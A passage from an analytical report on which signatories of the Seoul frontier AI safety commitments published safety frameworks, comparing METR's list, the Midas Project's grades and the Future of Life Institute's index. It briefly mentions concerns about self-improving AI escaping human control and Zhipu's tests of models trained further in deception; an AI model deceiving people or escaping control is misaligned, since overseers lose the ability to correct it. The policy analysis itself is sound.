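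Another objection to treating the two pledges as equivalent is that DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones. If keeping the Chinese commitments were enough to keep Seoul's, DeepSeek would have kept a pledge it never made, and Zhipu's signature in Seoul would have added nothing.

The argument from domestic regulation has become stronger. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, observes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. But official attention is widening. Under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, called for vigilance about whether self-improving AI might develop beyond human foresight and control (*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026). *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) likewise reported that the regulator had flagged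 loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

Closer regulation would not fulfil the signatories' promise to tell the public what their limits are, because a regulator in Beijing can know Zhipu's thresholds without anyone else learning them. It might well do more for safety than any voluntary framework, though.

### Openness as a form of security

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, disputes the idea that powerful models are safer behind barriers. In an internal memo that Bloomberg saw in July 2026, he argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

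Some evidence supports him. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models hindered the investigation. Defenders who can run a capable model on their own machines do not need a foreign company's permission to use it. Zhipu also says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel.

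The reply is that if a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it or cut off users, but nobody can recall the released weights of an open one. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI adds that attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals take longer.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are, and the evidence on that is uneven. American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Zhipu's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

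Tang may be right that openness helps defenders more than attackers, at least for some models. The Seoul commitments are compatible with this view, since they do not forbid open weights and they let each company set its own thresholds. If anything, Tang's argument is a reason to publish a framework. Zhipu could have set a high threshold for cyber risk and defended it with his argument, and critics could then have asked what evidence would change his mind.

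Zhipu may not have the final decision on its own releases. Chinese officials have been considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that Beijing might eventually consider some models too dangerous to release openly.

### MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute

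The case against the remaining three companies, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, is less certain. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve published frameworks included none from them. That is weak evidence, since an English-language survey could easily miss a document in Chinese or Arabic, and a company could have published one since. None of the three has been prominent in showing how it kept the promise, but that does not prove that all of them broke it.

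MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes language models and a popular video generator called Hailuo. The company was still releasing large open-weight language models in late 2025, so the questions about Zhipu's releases apply to it too.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former Google executive, founded 01.AI, which built the Yi models. In January 2025 Lee said the company would stop pursuing the largest models and concentrate on smaller ones and business applications. A month later it signed the Seoul commitments, which concern frontier models. If 01.AI no longer trains anything near the frontier, it could reasonably honour the commitments by saying so in a short public statement and promising to write a framework before starting again.

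The Technology Innovation Institute, unlike MiniMax and 01.AI, had nearly nine months to meet the deadline. It develops the Falcon models and releases their weights. Falcon 180B was among the largest open models in 2023, but the institute has since focused on much smaller ones, which would need only a light framework. G42, also in Abu Dhabi, had published an example of such a framework by the deadline.

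## Who checked the pledges: outside trackers and AI summits

ITU took the compliance figures in its 2025 report on AI governance from a tracker run by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. Britain and South Korea, which obtained the pledge, do not seem to have published any figures of their own. METR and the Future of Life Institute have done much of the remaining checking. METR lists companies' published safety frameworks, and the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, grades leading developers on safety in general.

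### Who published, country by country

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a web page that links to companies' frameworks. METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing it, so inclusion shows only that the company published something METR accepts as a framework for severe risks. The following count is based on the list as of December 2025.

| Country | Signatories | Published | Not published |
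|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) | |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 (Naver) | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

METR mentions IBM and Samsung separately from the other companies in the last column. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published its framework for on-device AI.

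Nine of the eleven American signatories had published frameworks, compared with two of the seven non-Western ones, or three if Samsung is counted. Without the four companies that joined in February 2025, the counts are seven of nine American signatories and two of five non-Western ones. Joining late does little to explain why MiniMax and 01.AI had not published, because the two late American signatories, Magic and NVIDIA, both have frameworks on the list.

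The number of published frameworks has not changed since shortly after the deadline. METR counted twelve in both March and December 2025. In a 2026 revision of their study, Stelling and colleagues still named six signatories that had published no framework, including Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. The deadline probably helped, since Alaga and colleagues had found only four frameworks in September 2024, but companies that missed it had no new deadline to meet.

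METR also records what each framework contains, which allows a stricter count. Nine of the twelve have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting release and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. These six come from five of the eleven American signatories and one of the seven non-Western ones. Naver is not among them because METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting development in its 2024 framework.

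Cohere also drops out because it has none of the three. Its framework covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere deliberately left out self-replicating AI and nuclear risks because it thought the research on them was too immature. They gave Cohere's framework an overall score of 8%, the lowest of the twelve and just below Naver's 10%. If Samsung's framework is too narrow to count, Cohere's is borderline.

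Mistral, the other Western signatory from outside the United States, published nothing. It did sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The office may therefore have a document from Mistral that the public has never seen. Being Western clearly did not guarantee a good result, although two companies are too few to say much about Canada or France.

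### The Midas Project's grades

The Seoul Commitment Tracker assessed the original sixteen signatories against the pledge itself. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results on 19 February, nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. The Midas Project also found that all the companies' thresholds were vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

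According to the ITU's summary of the same tracker, six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. A company could evidently meet every commitment and still get no better than a B-, because the grade also reflected the quality of its policy.

The announcement gives an individual grade only for Anthropic, but the six companies that got an F may be the six of the original sixteen signatories missing from METR's list of published frameworks: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. If so, three of the five original non-Western signatories failed, compared with three of the other eleven, and Naver and G42 were among the ten companies that at least partly complied. This is an inference from matching numbers, and the Midas Project may have drawn the line somewhere else.

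The Midas Project's findings conflict with a simple reading of METR's comparison on at least one company, Meta. The Midas Project named Meta among the companies that had not done everything they promised, yet METR found thresholds and both kinds of halting rule in Meta's framework. METR records whether an element is present, but does not judge whether it is good enough to satisfy the pledge.

### Zhipu's D-

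Zhipu is the only non-Western signatory in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July and covers nine developers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Zhipu got a D- overall and a D- for safety frameworks. It got Fs for risk assessment, existential safety and governance, and its best grade was a C-, for current harms.

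One of the index's 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments. It records that Zhipu and Mistral signed and that neither has published a framework. Zhipu confirmed its own lack of one in the institute's survey, choosing the answer that it had no official framework published "(yet)". It is therefore unlikely that foreign researchers overlooked a Zhipu framework in Chinese.

Some of Zhipu's other survey answers are more favourable. It said it had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if testing showed that a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Zhipu's answer implies that it has an internal limit, although it may only have been describing what it thinks Chinese rules require. Even if it has such a limit, keeping it internal would not meet its Seoul promise to publish its thresholds.

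Zhipu also reported having a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, and holding at least one live emergency drill in the past year. It said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, though this would not affect downloaded copies. Before releasing its then flagship, it tested what the model could do after extra training in deception or autonomous operation. It did not report similar tests for biology or cyberattacks, which would have been more useful for judging whether to release the weights. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims.

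Comparing Zhipu with Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, gives some reason to doubt that signing changed Zhipu's behaviour. Four of the nine companies in the index have no published framework, and two of those four signed the commitments.

| Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 | Signed in Seoul | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| D- | Zhipu | Alibaba |
| F | Mistral | DeepSeek |

The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba slightly more credit for having dedicated safety teams. They also gave some credit for signing safety commitments, which for the three Chinese companies meant those made in China, but one reviewer dismissed these as generic. Seven months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given Zhipu a D- for frameworks and Alibaba an F, so any lead Zhipu had was gone by July.

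Four companies are a tiny sample, and the grades do not measure whether a company kept its commitments. The institute's experts graded Zhipu against the same absolute standard as Alibaba, which made no commitments in Seoul. That makes sense for a safety index, but it means that promising a framework and not delivering it did not lower Zhipu's grade.

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approach a red line, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. The Seoul commitments make no exception for what competitors do. In METR's comparison, these four were among the six companies whose frameworks had thresholds and both halting rules. If their retreats are as serious as the reviewers think, only Microsoft and G42 remain of the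 six, and G42 has never had to use its halting rules.

### How far to trust the trackers

The most obvious problem with the outside trackers is their coverage. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly from a leaderboard of model performance, so its index omits six of the seven non-Western signatories. The Midas Project graded only the original sixteen signatories, leaving out MiniMax and 01.AI. Only METR's list includes every signatory, but it gives only the names of most companies without a framework.

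Outside trackers can also miss documents. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, appears to have covered only three companies' policies, although Naver had published its framework in June. METR added Naver later. It could also have missed frameworks from MiniMax, 01.AI or the Technology Innovation Institute, none of which has a published survey answer like Zhipu's that would show whether it has one. But by now, a company that had a framework and saw itself on a public list of those without one could have sent METR a link.

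G42's results raise a different worry, because METR and SaferAI both helped with its framework and later assessed it. This hardly matters for METR's assessment, since anyone can see that G42 published a framework with thresholds. SaferAI's scores involve far more judgement. Stelling and colleagues placed G42 third of the twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. They disclose SaferAI's role and publish a reason for every score, so a sceptic can check whether the scores were generous. The most likely effect of the help is innocent, since a company that takes advice from people who study good frameworks will tend to write one that those people score well.

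A bigger limitation is that the 24% score measures only what G42 wrote down, and a company can score well without keeping its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing the model and its test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Outside reviewers set the grades, which limits the institute's influence, but the institute chose the reviewers and the indicators. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, including Zhipu but not Alibaba, so the reviewers had more information about Zhipu.

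None of this casts much doubt on the trackers' shared finding that Naver and G42 published safety frameworks and Zhipu did not. The trackers are much less reliable on whether the companies that published have done what they said, and an official reviewer with access to those companies could help check that.

### What happened in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the obvious occasion to ask which companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. In their closing statement, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not say which companies had kept them. China and South Korea signed the statement. Britain, which had helped obtain the pledge, did not sign, nor did the United States.

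France, the host, had also changed the summit's focus, naming it the AI Action Summit after Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. The Future of Life Institute quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency.

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It came a year after the deadline, which would have been a natural time to check the pledges again. There is little sign that it put pressure on the companies that had missed the deadline. Zhipu and Mistral had no framework in December 2025 and still had none in June 2026.

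### Should summits review compliance?

The ITU reports recommendations to make the summits more permanent, with a clearer agenda and more lasting effect. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project argues that governments and civil society have to make sure companies do not benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring while failing to keep them. Together, these ideas point towards using the summits to review companies' pledges, though neither is a detailed proposal for doing so.

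The pledge's origins also made the next summit a natural place to check it. Two governments obtained the pledge at one summit and made the next one the deadline, so a company could reasonably have expected someone in Paris to ask about it. The summits bring together governments whose companies have no common regulator. South Korea can question Naver and China can question Zhipu, but an American official who wants to know what became of Zhipu's promise has few other places to raise it. Asking would have taken little effort, since a host could have read out the names of the companies that had published their safety frameworks by February 2025 and invited the rest to explain themselves.

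The objections are serious, though. Each host sets its own priorities, as Paris and New Delhi show, and a host that wants to attract AI investment has little reason to embarrass the companies it has invited. Governments may also protect their own companies. Korean ministers, for example, seem unlikely to announce that Samsung had not fully met its commitments. Britain would have been better placed, since none of the twenty signatories has its headquarters there, but it has no authority over a company in Abu Dhabi or Beijing.

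Governments can enforce safety rules within their own jurisdictions, which summits cannot do. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days. The Future of Life Institute observes that the large American developers published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The law may explain why they have kept working on their frameworks, but not why most of them first published one, since METR had already counted twelve in March 2025.

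For the non-Western signatories, national law looks less promising as a substitute. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets safety, transparency and accountability obligations for high-risk and generative AI, according to the OECD. Naver dropped biological weapons and loss of control from its framework. The Act did not require this, but the case shows that a company can follow its national law closely while moving away from its Seoul commitments. Chinese rules don't require Zhipu to publish its limits.

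AI safety institutes could do some of the checking. Freshfields reported that ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to set up a network of them. These government bodies have the technical staff that a summit lacks, and they do not depend on the host's agenda. But China and the United Arab Emirates were not among the ten, so five of the seven non-Western signatories come from countries outside that agreement. The institutes can still test any model whose weights are public, as the American one did with GLM-5.2. Such tests show what the model can do, but the institutes would have to ask Zhipu whether it has a rule for cancelling a release.

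A standard public table seems the most realistic option, and something close to it already exists. In February 2025 the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, launched a reporting scheme in which AI developers answer the same questions on safety and governance. The OECD publishes their answers in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taken part, according to the Future of Life Institute. Zhipu has not, and the institute notes that it is not based in a G7 country. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are also outside the G7, so a similar table for the Seoul commitments would be most useful for the companies the G7 scheme is least likely to reach.

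Such a table could have one row for each signatory, with columns for a link to its framework, the page that sets out its thresholds, its rule on halting and its latest implementation report. A company that believes it has no frontier models could say so in its row, which would give Samsung and 01.AI an honest way to answer. Nobody would need to agree on a grade, and no government would have to criticise its own companies. The summits would only have to publish the table on a fixed date, including any blanks. An organisation such as the OECD or ITU would be a safer choice to maintain it between meetings than a summit host, whose role ends with the event.
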